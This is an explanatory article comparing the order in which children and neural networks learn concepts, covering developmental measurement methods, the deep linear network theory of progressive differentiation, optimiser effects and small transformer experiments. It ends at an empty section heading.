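# Do Neural Networks Acquire Concepts in the Same Order as Children?

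## How learning order is measured in children and in networks

Learning order is the sequence in which a learner masters a set of concepts or skills. A concept is a distinction that a learner can use to sort cases and to generalise to new ones. A child who has the concept *bird*, for example, can pick out birds she has never seen before and will expect them to fly. Developmental psychologists have studied learning order in children for decades. Since about 1990, cognitive scientists have also studied it in artificial neural networks, the computer programs behind today's language and image models. Networks also learn some distinctions before others, and some make mistakes that disappear with further training. Whether the two orders match depends a good deal on how researchers decide when a concept has been learned, and the methods they use for children and for networks have little in common.

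### What a network is and how it learns

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. The weights store what the network has learned. An input sets the activity of the first layer of units, this activity passes forward through the weighted connections, and the last layer produces the answer.

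The network's weights start out small and random, so its first answers are no better than guesses. The training program then repeats one cycle many times. It presents an example, compares the network's output with the right answer, and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This procedure is called gradient descent. Back-propagation carries the error backwards through the layers so that the early weights can be corrected too. One round of adjustments is a training step, and one pass through the whole set of examples is an epoch.

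Much of the work on learning order goes back to one small network, which began as a reply to an older theory of memory. In the 1960s M. Ross Quillian proposed that memory holds concepts in a tree, with canary under bird, bird under animal and animal under living thing. Each fact is stored at the highest level where it holds, so "can fly" is stored under bird and canary inherits it. This scheme saves space, but it handles exceptions poorly (most plants have leaves, but a pine has needles), and it did not explain how a child would build the tree.

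*Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2003) describes the models that followed. In 1981 Geoffrey Hinton replaced the tree with patterns of activity, in which similar things share properties because their patterns overlap. He had to set the patterns by hand, but back-propagation, which arrived in the mid-1980s, let a network learn them. David Rumelhart then built a simplified version of Hinton's model, published in 1990 and again with Peter Todd in 1993. Its input has one unit for each of eight living things (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish, salmon) and one for each of four relations (is a, is, can, has). Given "canary" and "can", the network must switch on "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing" and leave everything else off. The input does not show which living things are related, since the unit for pine is no more like the unit for oak than it is like the unit for salmon.

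The network has a layer of eight units between its input and output, and the pattern of activity across these units represents each item. Rogers and McClelland paused training at intervals and compared the patterns. After 50 epochs, the patterns for all eight items were nearly alike. After 100, the plants had separated from the animals, but the finer detail was still wrong, with the oak closer to the rose than to the pine. By epoch 150, the similarities among the eight patterns matched Quillian's whole hierarchy. Learning broad distinctions first and finer ones within them later is called progressive differentiation.

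Rumelhart had not been trying to model children. McClelland noticed afterwards that the sequence resembled what the psychologist Frank Keil had reported of children's concepts, and the resemblance is somewhat more interesting because nobody had built it in. But the training facts came straight from Quillian's tree, so the hierarchy was already in the data. Critics doubted that the result carried over to real concepts. Jones and McClelland (2025), in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge*, recall that commentators argued in 2008 that real semantic knowledge cannot come from statistical learning alone. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, gave an exact explanation of why the broad split comes first, though for a simpler kind of network.

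The simulation also shows that the point at which a network seems to have learned a concept depends on whether one measures its internal patterns or its answers. The internal patterns had the right structure at epoch 150, but the network needed about 1,500 epochs, roughly ten times as long, to activate every correct property above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Checkpoints and probes

A modern language model learns by the same kind of nudging on a much larger scale. In pretraining, its main training stage, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way, and anyone who has a series of them can examine the model at different "ages".

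A probe is a test of whether a checkpoint has a particular concept or skill. For instance, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often the model gave the grammatical one the higher probability. They ran 96 such probes every 100 training steps. As they point out, this testing does not disturb the model's learning. It leaves the checkpoint unchanged, whereas a child who takes a test gains one more experience.

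Many researchers use "probe" more narrowly, for a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal activity. Kendiukhov (2025) points out in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that a successful classifier shows that the information is present in the activity, but the model may not use it, and a powerful enough classifier may be computing the property itself.

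The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely learning order can be measured. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the first trillion tokens of training, using checkpoints they describe as roughly 20 billion tokens apart. If a model learns two skills between one checkpoint and the next, it appears to have learned them at the same time.

### How psychologists date a concept in a child

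Infants cannot answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at things, a technique that Robert Fantz pioneered in the late 1950s. In the habituation version, the experimenter shows one picture repeatedly until the infant loses interest, and then shows a new one. *What's in a look?* (Aslin, 2007) gives the customary criterion for losing interest as a 50% fall in average looking time over three successive trials, measured against the first three. If looking time recovers more than it does in infants who get no change, the infant must have told the two pictures apart. To test for a category, the experimenter shows a series of different pictures, such as dogs, and then a cat and an unfamiliar dog. Longer looking at the cat counts as evidence that the infant had grouped the dogs.

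Looking times are an uncertain guide to what infants have learned. Equal looking times can reflect different mental processes. In Aslin's example, a politician's husband and a member of the opposing party watch her speech with the same steady gaze, one out of affection and the other looking for points to attack. An infant may also tell two pictures apart without preferring either, so a null result is weak evidence that the infant can't distinguish them. In the category test, the experimenter's choice of pictures can push the result either way, because the cat stands out less when the dogs vary a lot. Comparisons across ages, which are needed to establish a learning order, are difficult because an older infant may do better through better visual memory alone. Some infants who have met the habituation criterion also go on to look longer at the *familiar* picture. *ManyBabies 5*, the plan for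 a large study of this reversal, acknowledges that the causes of infants' visual preferences remain poorly understood. An age estimated from looking time is therefore best treated as an upper limit, since infants may have made the distinction earlier.

To test toddlers, an experimenter puts a jumble of toy animals and vehicles in front of a child and records which ones she touches in succession. If she touches several animals in a row more often than chance would predict, she presumably treats them as a group. Older children can sort pictures into piles. Once children can talk, experimenters can ask them about properties directly, such as whether a worm has legs, and the answers can reveal false beliefs as well as gaps in their knowledge. Jones and McClelland cite work from 1998 in which children attributed legs to animals that have none.

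The last main source is speech. Evanson and colleagues used recordings of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 to 71 months, in which a sentence type counted as learned only if it appeared in the child's sample. The samples averaged 151 utterances, so a child could easily know a rare construction without using it. For single words, researchers more often give parents a checklist. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, uses the common definition of a word's age of acquisition, which is the age at which 50% of children produce it. This age describes a group of children, while a curve for one model describes a single learner, so the two are less similar than they look.

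A looking-time test requires a child only to see and remember, while a naming test requires the child to know a word and pronounce it. If one study uses looking time to estimate when children learn the concept *animal*, and another uses speech to estimate when they learn *dog*, *animal* will probably appear to come first. That order may reflect only the difference between the tests. A fair comparison has to use the same method for every concept.

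### Two clocks

Children's learning is timed by age and networks' learning by training steps or tokens, with no obvious way to convert one to the other. Age reflects brain growth as well as experience, whereas a network's weights change only through training. The amount of input also differs. Frank estimates that a child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month, or roughly 30 to 40 million at most by age three. Even openly released language models routinely train on trillions of words. At a million words a month, a child would need over 80,000 years to hear one trillion.

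Children and networks can be compared on the order in which they acquire skills and on whether a skill declines before improving again, because neither depends on the scale used to measure learning time, as long as that scale always runs forward. Steepness does depend on the scale. A jump that looks sudden when plotted against training steps can look gradual against their logarithm, which many studies of language models use. A claim that both learn "in sudden stages" therefore needs more care, though it makes sense when one skill improves sharply while others plotted on the same scale stay flat. Frank makes a fuller comparison possible by plotting both kinds of learner against words of input. On that shared scale, children gain more and more from each new word, while language models do not.

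### What "the same order" can mean

The most modest claim is that children and networks reach the criterion on the same skills in the same order. Researchers usually express the agreement as a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. When there are few skills, the orders can easily match by chance. Three skills can be learned in only six orders, so a network that learned them in random order would match the children one time in six.

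A stronger claim is that the learning curves also have the same shape, with the same plateaus and temporary errors. Learning skills in the same order does not guarantee this. Evanson and colleagues contrast a learner that masters each skill before starting the next with one that improves on all of them from the start, at different speeds. Both can reach the passing score for each skill at the same times. Telling them apart requires frequent testing, which is easy with a network's checkpoints but very hard with two-year-olds.

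The strongest claim is that children and networks learn in the same order for the same reason. A simple sentence may come before a nested one because it is more common or because it takes fewer operations to process, and Evanson and colleagues say that their results cannot separate the two explanations. In children, maturation may also affect the order. Testing these explanations requires an intervention, such as making nested sentences common and checking whether the order changes. Researchers can retrain a network on altered text, but they cannot alter a child's first five years of language in the same way, so evidence about cause in children will usually be less direct. A shared order alone is rather weak evidence that children and networks will learn the same concept next.

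### Where to draw the line

The order in which a single learner acquires skills can depend on the definition of "learned", even with a perfect record of its progress. Liu and colleagues distinguish two definitions. Under an absolute threshold, a skill counts as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes a fixed level, such as 50%. Under a relative threshold, it counts as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy reaches a fixed share, such as 90%, of the learner's highest accuracy on that skill.

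The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of two invented networks, Red and Blue, at forming plurals and naming capital cities at five checkpoints. It also shows the checkpoint at which each skill would count as learned under each definition.

| Network and skill | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% of own best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, plurals | 20 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 95 | 2 | 5 |
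| Red, capitals | 10 | 30 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Blue, plurals | 20 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 62 | 3 | 3 |
| Blue, capitals | 5 | 15 | 30 | 52 | 70 | 4 | 5 |

Both networks learn plurals before capitals under the absolute threshold. Under the relative threshold, Blue still learns plurals first, but Red learns capitals first. Red is better at plurals than at capitals at every checkpoint. It reaches the relative threshold later for plurals only because its performance on them keeps improving, while its performance on capitals stalls early at a mediocre level.

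The absolute threshold also has weaknesses. If it is raised to 80%, neither network ever counts as having learned capitals, and Blue counts as having learned nothing. It also ignores how well a learner could score by guessing, which is 50% on a choice between two sentences and almost zero on naming a capital. The relative threshold can be used for hard skills and for learners whose scores stay low, but it can give an early date to a skill that the learner never becomes good at, and it depends on when training stops. If Red's training had ended at checkpoint 4, its plurals would have had an earlier date. The absolute threshold seems preferable for judging whether a learner can do something yet, and the relative one for judging how far it has progressed in its own learning.

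Published studies use both relative and fixed thresholds, sometimes in the same paper. Evanson and colleagues rank their 96 probes by the time a model takes to reach 90% of its final accuracy, but use a fixed threshold of 55% when they compare the models with children. For single words, researchers commonly track surprisal, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the word that came next (a probability of one in eight gives a surprisal of three bits). *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) fits an S-shaped curve to each word's surprisal and sets the threshold partly by the lowest surprisal the model reaches on that word, as a stand-in for adult understanding. This threshold is relative, although the paper compares it to the point at which half of children say a word. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) reports acquisition dates at a threshold of 0.50 and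 also averages them over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so that the results depend less on one arbitrary choice. Averaging doesn't help when a learner gets worse before it gets better, and fitting an S-shaped curve hides temporary errors because the curve moves in only one direction.

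## Why deep networks learn broad distinctions first

Rumelhart's network separated plants from animals before it distinguished the finer groups, although nothing in its training procedure favours broad categories over narrow ones. Saxe and colleagues explained this order using a network simple enough that one can write down its state at every moment of training. The same three researchers had solved the underlying equations earlier, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). They found that even this simple network goes through long plateaus followed by rapid improvement, much as ordinary networks do. Their later paper applies the solution to concept learning.

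### A network with an exact solution

In an ordinary network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a nonlinear function, for instance one that flattens out at high values. A deep linear network leaves out the nonlinear function, so its units only add. Call the weights from the input to the hidden layer W₁ and the weights from the hidden layer to the output W₂. The network's prediction for an input x is then

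ŷ = W₂W₁x

The product W₂W₁ is also a table of weights, so a network with a single layer of weights could compute everything that this one can. The second layer changes only how the network learns, which is convenient for theory because researchers can attribute any difference between the deep and shallow networks to learning.

Each adjustment during training reflects one item only. But if the learning rate (the size of the adjustments) is small, the weights hardly move during one epoch, and one can average the adjustments over the epoch and treat them as a smooth change:

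τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σyx − W₂W₁Σx)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σyx − W₂W₁Σx)W₁ᵀ

Here t is time in epochs, τ is a time constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks, and ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns. Σx, the input correlation, measures how much the inputs overlap. Σyx, the input–output correlation, measures how strongly each property goes with each input. The network's training depends only on these two correlation tables.

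The bracket in both equations is the remaining error, which is the structure in the data minus the part the network already reproduces. Each equation multiplies this error by the weights of the *other* layer, so learning is slow when those weights are tiny, even if the error is large.

### Splitting the data into modes

Singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, rewrites any table as a sum of simple patterns. The patterns for Σyx are the modes of the training data. Each mode has a score for every item, a score for every property and a singular value that measures its overall strength. In a mode that contrasts animals with plants, the canary, the salmon and the property "can move" have positive scores, while the oak, the rose and the property "has roots" have negative scores. The mode's contribution to the cell for a given item and property is the product of their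 two scores and the singular value.

Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and the initial weights are small. The modes then barely interfere with one another, and the two large equations break up into a small pair for each mode. Let s be the mode's singular value, and let c and d be the strengths with which the first and second layers carry it:

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

Starting from small weights, c and d stay roughly equal. Their product a = cd is the strength of the mode in the network as a whole, and it follows

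τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is the equation for logistic growth, which also describes a population filling a limited habitat. Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to a, which is still tiny. It then speeds up and finally levels off as a approaches s. If the mode starts at strength a₀, the solution is the S-shaped curve

a(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The singular value sits inside the exponential, so a stronger mode has a higher rate of compound growth. The time that a mode needs to rise from a small strength ε to within ε of its final value is approximately

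(τ/s)·ln(s/ε)

The logarithm changes slowly, so a mode that is twice as strong takes a little over half as long to learn. Smaller initial weights lengthen the flat stretch before the rise but barely change how long the rise takes. With very small initial weights, the rise takes up a small fraction of the total time, so learning looks like a series of stages.

In a shallow network there is no other layer to multiply by. The strength b of a mode follows τ db/dt = s − b, and starting from zero it is

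b(t) = s(1 − exp(−t/τ))

A stronger mode has a larger final value, but it grows proportionally faster, so every mode reaches half its final strength at about 0.69τ. The time to come within ε of the final value is τ·ln(s/ε), where s appears only inside the logarithm, so it varies little between modes.

### Four living things

In a small example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. As in Rumelhart's network, each item has its own input unit ("one-hot" coding). With correlations summed over the four items, the input correlation is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and the input–output correlation is the table of which items have which properties.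 Averaging over the items instead, with the inputs rescaled to keep the input correlation at the identity, would halve every singular value without changing their order.

The squares of the singular values come from counting shared properties. The canary has three properties in common with itself, two with the salmon, and one each with the oak and the rose. For a split between two groups, the squared singular value is an item's total overlap with its own group, itself included, minus its total overlap with the other group. This is (3 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 3 for the animal–plant split, and 3 − 2 = 1 for both the canary–salmon and oak–rose splits. For the mode that represents what all four items have in common, all the overlaps are added, giving 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The singular values are therefore √7, √3, 1 and 1, or about 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1.

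With a₀ = 0.001, the common mode reaches half its final strength at about 1.49τ, the animal–plant mode at 2.15τ and the two finest modes at 3.45τ. The table gives each mode's strength as a percentage of its final value.

| Time | Deep: common mode | Deep: animal–plant | Deep: canary–salmon, oak–rose | Shallow: every mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 7 | 2 | 1 | 63 |
| 2τ | 94 | 37 | 5 | 86 |
| 3τ | 100 | 95 | 29 | 95 |
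| 4τ | 100 | 100 | 75 | 98 |
| 5τ | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 |

The same order appears in the network's answers. When the deep network has learned little beyond the common mode, it gives every item the average of the whole set: 1 for growing, 0.5 for moving, 0.5 for having roots and 0.25 for each of the four individual properties. The animal–plant mode then raises moving to 1 for the canary and the salmon and lowers it to 0 for the plants, and does the reverse for roots. The network still does not distinguish the two animals, so it gives the salmon 0.5 for flying, an error that the canary–salmon mode later removes. In the shallow network, by contrast, the scores for "the canary grows", "the canary moves" and "the canary flies" rise together from start to finish.

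### Why broad splits are strong in tree-shaped data

The counting rule also explains why the animal–plant mode was stronger than the canary–salmon mode. A broad category has more members, so an item's overlap with its own side adds up to a larger sum, as long as items on the same side resemble one another more than they resemble items on the other side.

Saxe and colleagues proved this for data sets generated by a model loosely based on evolution. Each property starts at the top of a family tree as +1 or −1, with equal probability, and has a small chance of switching sign on each branch as it passes down. The items sit at the tips, and items with a more recent common ancestor agree on more properties. For any regular tree of this kind with enough properties, the singular values shrink from the top level to the bottom. For example, with eight items on a tree that forks three times and a 15%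 chance of a switch on each branch, the squared singular values divided by the number of properties are about 1.50 for the top split, 1.01 for the middle splits and 0.51 for the bottom ones. In larger trees with the same number of branches at every fork, the learning time grows roughly exponentially with the level, so the network can learn fine distinctions very late.

The network doesn't learn a category earlier just because it is abstract, as a modified version of the four-item example shows. Saxe and colleagues add one property, bright colour, which only the canary and the rose have. The animal–plant mode keeps its strength of 1.73, but a bright–dull mode now appears at about 1.36, above the finest remaining mode at 1. The salmon is part of this new contrast although its own properties haven't changed, because the modes depend on the whole table. If the canary and the rose shared five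 such properties instead of one, the bright–dull mode would have a strength of about 1.78. The network would then group the canary with the rose before it separated animals from plants, even though most people would call colour the more superficial distinction.

To predict a learning order, one therefore needs to know how many properties vary with each concept in the learner's own training data and how many items show those properties, as well as which concepts are more general.

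### How strong a category must be

Some categories, such as dogs, seem natural, while others, such as red things that cannot swim, seem contrived. Psychologists call the natural ones coherent and have often explained them as tight clusters of items with many shared features. This explanation is somewhat circular, since one has to know which features matter to pick out the members, and has to know the members to tell which features matter.

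Saxe and colleagues give a definition that avoids the circle. They imagine N_o items and N_f features that occur mostly at random. Hidden among them is a category of K_o items and K_f features. Within the category each feature occurs with probability p, and everywhere else with a lower probability q. The coherence of the category is

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] · K_oK_f / √(N_oN_f)

The part in square brackets measures how far the category's features stand out from the background. The rest measures how large the category is compared with its surroundings. In very large data sets, there is a sharp threshold at C = 1. Below it, no mode matches the category, however long the network trains. Above it, a mode starts to match, and the match improves as C rises. The network finds the category's members and features together because each mode contains scores for both.

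Suppose an environment has 1,000 items and 1,600 features, and the features of a category occur 40% of the time inside it and 10% of the time elsewhere. A category of 40 items and 40 features then has a coherence of about 1.26, while one of 30 items and 30 features has a coherence of 0.71, which is too low for the network to learn it. The paper describes the larger category as easy to learn, but that seems generous, because the formula in its supplement gives a correlation below 0.5 between the mode the network finds and the true category.

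For nested categories, Saxe and colleagues define coherence as the singular value of the matching mode. It follows that a deep linear network learns more coherent categories sooner. In the evolutionary trees above, the network therefore always learns the broadest categories first. This is a difficulty for the theory because people are usually quickest to name things at a middle level ("bird" before "animal" or "robin"), which psychologists call the basic level.

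### When the middle level comes first

A different pattern of similarities can reverse the order. Suppose eight items form a three-level tree. The top level divides them into two halves of four, the middle level divides each half into two pairs, and the bottom level separates the members of each pair. Each item has a similarity of 3 to itself, 2 to the other member of its pair, −0.5 to each of the other two items in its half, and 0 to everything in the other half. If each property counts as +1 when an item has it and −1 when it doesn't, a negative similarity means that two items differ on more properties than they match on.

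The counting rule again gives the squared singular values:

| Split | Similarity to own side | Similarity to other side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top: half against half | 3 + 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Middle: pair against pair | 3 + 2 = 5 | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | 6 |
| Bottom: item against item | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The middle level is now the strongest because the dissimilarity between neighbouring pairs both makes the pairs easier to tell apart and makes each half less uniform. With a₀ = 0.001, the middle modes reach half strength first, at about 1.59τ, followed by the top split at 1.90τ and the bottom splits at 3.45τ.

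Saxe and colleagues describe the condition as negative similarity between categories at the middle level. For a regular tree, the rule makes this more exact. The middle level is learned before the top level when items in neighbouring middle categories are less alike than items in different top categories. For example, a robin would have to be less like a salmon than like an oak. This can happen if the learner mainly notices features like wings and fins. A robin and a salmon differ on both, whereas a robin and an oak differ only on wings, since neither has fins. If the learner also notices that robins and salmon both move, eat and have eyes, the middle level can lose its advantage.

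The theory therefore allows either order, depending on which properties the learner encounters. The basic-level advantage may not need this explanation, however. Saxe and colleagues point out that the advantage usually appears in naming tasks at later ages, where word frequency may contribute, so it need not conflict with an earlier broad-to-fine order in understanding. But they add that it also appears in experiments that use artificial categories and tightly control frequency.

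### What the order depends on

Saxe and colleagues call progressive differentiation "an inevitable consequence of deep learning dynamics" in hierarchical data, but this holds only under certain conditions, and realistic training often breaks at least one of them.

#### Small initial weights

The network learns modes at different times because the S-shaped curve has a long flat start, which large initial weights remove. If the second layer starts with a large strength D for every mode, the factor d in the first layer's equation stays nearly constant, and each mode approaches its final value at a rate of about D²/τ, whatever its singular value. The deep network then behaves like a shallow one and learns all its modes at about the same time.

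This is an example of lazy training, a term from *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) for training in which a network behaves throughout like a linear approximation around its starting weights. The opposite is rich training, in which the internal representations change to fit the task. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) solved the training dynamics across the whole range between the two for deep linear networks. Apart from the overall size of the weights, a large enough imbalance between the layers also makes training lazy, and the S-shaped learning curves then become exponential ones that are the same for every mode. Dominé and colleagues tested this on the hierarchy of living things. When the two layers started in balance, the similarities between internal representations came to match the hierarchy. With a strong imbalance, the layer with the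 larger weights kept a representation unrelated to the task.

How small the initial weights must be depends heavily on the data. In the four-item example with a₀ = 0.001, the stages overlap: when the animal–plant mode reaches 90% of its final strength, the finest modes are already at 21%. Keeping them below 10% at that point would require an a₀ of about 0.00013. If two modes differed in strength by only 10%, the same separation would require an a₀ of roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹, which no one would choose in practice. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) proved that this extreme sensitivity is specific to networks with two layers of weights. With three layers, their bounds put the required a₀ for the same two modes between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴, so deeper networks can show clear stages under more ordinary conditions.

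Researchers who want to see the stages can choose small initial weights. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), for example, reuses the eight-item hierarchy with random initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.001. Small initial weights also help justify treating the modes separately, because the network's weights then line up with the modes of the data early in training.

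#### Slow learning

The averaged equations hold only if the weights change little within an epoch. When the correlations are averaged over examples, this requires a learning rate much smaller than 1/(s₁P), where s₁ is the largest singular value and P is the number of examples, so a data set with stronger structure needs a lower rate. At higher rates, each item noticeably shifts the weights towards its own properties. The network's state then depends partly on which items it saw last, and the modes of the whole data set alone no longer determine how it learns.

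#### Nearly uncorrelated inputs

One-hot inputs don't encode any similarity between a canary and a salmon. Real inputs usually do encode similarities between items, since two birds look alike in photographs. Correlated inputs can change the order in which a network learns distinctions, and can also create an order where the theory predicts none.

Suppose the inputs for the canary and the salmon overlap by half, as do those for the oak and the rose, while animal and plant inputs don't overlap at all. The input correlation then has a strength of 1.5 along the animal–plant direction and 0.5 along each of the finer directions, canary–salmon and oak–rose. A shallow network learns each direction at a speed proportional to this strength, so even without depth it learns the broad distinction first, reaching the halfway point at 0.46τ for the animal–plant split and 1.39τ for the finer splits.

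If a network trained on images learns *animal* before *dog*, the cause may be the structure of the properties, as in the theory, or it may be that animals look alike. We cannot tell which from the order alone. Most of the later mathematics does not help much either. Dominé and colleagues, for example, still assume uncorrelated inputs and list this among the limits of their work.

#### Gradient descent

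The 2019 theory also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers of large models generally use modified versions of it, called optimisers. One optimiser, Muon, has recently become popular for its speed, and DeepSeek used it to train its language model DeepSeek-V4. Muon reshapes each adjustment so that it has roughly equal strength in every direction. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares a simplified form of Muon with gradient descent in deep linear networks. Gradient descent learns a mode of strength s in a time proportional to 1/s, so strong modes finish first. With simplified Muon, all modes grow at the same speed until they reach their final strengths. This takes a time proportional to √s, so weak modes finish first.

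In the four-item example, simplified Muon would finish learning the canary–salmon mode before the animal–plant mode. Whether this counts as learning the finer distinction first depends on the threshold for calling a mode learned. All the modes have the same absolute strength until the weakest one stops growing, so they would all cross an absolute threshold below that level at the same time. If the threshold were relative to each mode's final strength, the finer distinctions would cross it first.

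Dragutinović and colleagues also tested the full version of Muon on a nonlinear image network. Each training image contained a handwritten digit and a single bright pixel whose position also indicated the correct answer. With gradient descent, the network relied on the digit for much longer before it began to use the pixel, while with Muon it learned to use both early on. This result fits the linear theory well. Making the pixel brighter shifted the advantage towards Muon, which again suggests that gradient descent responds to a feature's strength in the data rather than its depth or importance.

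A separate experiment suggests that learning one mode at a time also helps networks generalize. Dragutinović and colleagues trained linear networks to translate four numbers from seven input formats into seven output formats, but showed them only some of the format pairings. The network trained with gradient descent learned the common structure and handled the missing pairings correctly. The one trained with simplified Muon fitted the training pairings perfectly but failed on the rest.

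#### No nonlinearity

A deep linear network cannot represent anything that depends on context or combinations of inputs, and Saxe and colleagues say that the phenomena it captures cover very little of human semantic knowledge. Its value depends on whether nonlinear networks learn in a similar order. Some experiments suggest that they may, as does some mathematics. Gissin and colleagues derived the same growth equation for a simple network whose units square their inputs, using a slightly altered measure of error. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still presents deep linear networks as a useful simplification because they keep many typical behaviours of deep learning. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are a harder test of whether the similarity holds.

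### How a new fact spreads

The theory also covers how a learner generalizes a new fact. Someone who hears that oaks have an unfamiliar property may guess that roses have it too. Psychologists call this inductive projection and have reported that children project new properties more narrowly as they grow older.

To model it, Saxe and colleagues add one output unit for property x and train only the weights that lead to it from the hidden layer. All the other weights stay fixed, which protects what the network already knows. Let h_i be the pattern of hidden activity for the item that has the property, and h_j the pattern for some other item. After this training, the network's score for property x on the other item is

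(h_i · h_j) / |h_i|²

The score is 1 if the two patterns are identical and falls as they become less similar. As the network learns each mode, that mode adds a dimension to the hidden patterns, with a weight of √a(t). Early in training, the network has nearly the same pattern for everything, so it extends a new property to everything.

In the four-item example, the narrowing after the network learns that the oak has property x looks like this:

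| Modes learned so far | Score for the rose | Score for the canary |
|---|---|---|
| Common mode only | 1 | 1 |
| Common and animal–plant | 1 | 0.21 |
| All four | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The network's generalisations narrow because of the order in which it separates its representations, not because it is given a rule about how far to generalise. A data set that produced a different order would therefore produce a different pattern of generalisation. With the five showy properties above, for example, the network would at first extend a new fact about the canary more readily to the rose than to the salmon.

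*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) applies the same kind of mathematics to conclusions that follow from combining learned facts. A deep linear network can learn both premises and still fail to produce the conclusion, and one new fact that links them can suddenly make many conclusions available. When this happens also depends on the structure of the training data.

A network can, however, extend a new property sensibly along a hierarchy even if it learned all the levels at about the same time. Dominé and colleagues trained networks on the hierarchy, taught them a new property of one item and measured how they extended it to the others. When the weights into the hidden layer started out much larger than the weights out of it, the patterns in the hidden layer did not reflect the tree, and the new property did not spread along it. When the imbalance was reversed, training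 was just as lazy, but the small input weights still learned the structure of the tree, and the property spread to the right related items. It spread better as this imbalance grew.

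## Whether transformers also go from broad to fine

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, date from 2017. When a transformer learns to predict the next token, its error, called cross-entropy, is the surprisal of the actual next token.

A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it learns along with its other weights. Each layer then has two steps. In the first, attention, the network computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each token available to it. The better a key matches the query, the more information the current position takes from that key's token. A layer can run several of these attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. In the second step, a small feedforward network processes each position separately. Residual connections carry information around both steps, so a token can affect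 the output without passing through either. Finally, an output matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

The exact solution for deep linear networks does not apply to transformers, because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and softmax is nonlinear. To find out whether transformers also learn stronger modes first, researchers have mostly trained very small ones on data whose modes they can calculate.

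### A transformer trained on 92 sentences

Jones and McClelland rewrote Rumelhart's eight living things and four relations as 92 short sentences, such as "robin can fly". Their transformer had one layer with one attention head. Given the item and the relation, it had to predict the last word. Unlike Rumelhart's network, it could never be fully right, because "robin can" has three correct endings (grow, move and fly) and nothing in the sentence shows which one is coming. The lowest possible error, summed over all the sentences, is about 103, which is equivalent to choosing among roughly three equally likely endings each time.

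Learning had a fast phase and a slow one. In the fast phase, the network used almost only the relation. It learned that "can" goes with verbs like "grow" and "fly", and that "grow" follows "can" far more often than "sing" does. Learning these base rates, which are the same for every item, brought the error down to about 194, equivalent to choosing among roughly eight endings. In the slow phase, the network also began to use the item, and the error fell gradually towards its minimum.

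The base rates form the strongest mode in the data, and that alone would make a deep linear network learn them first. The transformer's layout gives them a second advantage. Information about the relation can go straight from the embedding to the output through two weight matrices, while information about the item has to go through attention and so passes through four. Jones and McClelland started every matrix at a strength of 0.5, so, ignoring the normalisation steps in between, the short route began with a strength of 0.25 (0.5²) and the long one with about 0.06 (0.5⁴).

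The item modes then appeared in order of strength. The strongest separated plants from animals, and the next two mainly separated birds from fish and trees from flowers. After these came a contrast between red and yellow things, and then the difference between the oak and the pine. As in the linear theory, stronger modes rose earlier, rose more steeply and ended higher. The network's answers followed the same sequence, including a period when it predicted that the pine had leaves. The colour contrast cuts across the category hierarchy, but it still appeared before the hierarchy's distinction between the oak and the pine.

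This is an easier test of the theory than it sounds. Attention stayed split evenly between the item and the relation throughout training, because changing the split does little to reduce error when a sentence has only one item. When Jones and McClelland fixed attention at one half each and removed the feedforward network, the learning curves were much the same. The reduced model is a product of weight matrices with some normalisation and a final softmax, which makes it close to a deep linear network. The result shows that the broad-to-fine order still appears with cross-entropy and softmax, but it is much weaker evidence about attention.

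Jones and McClelland also compared their network with ten pretrained language models. For each model, they measured how similar the embeddings of the eight items were to one another. These similarities had an average correlation of 0.73 with those in the small network. But eight items make only 28 pairs, and any model that separates plants from animals will show some positive correlation with the small network. The comparison also uses models that had already been trained, so it cannot show that they learned the distinctions in the same order as the small network.

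### Modes in ordinary text

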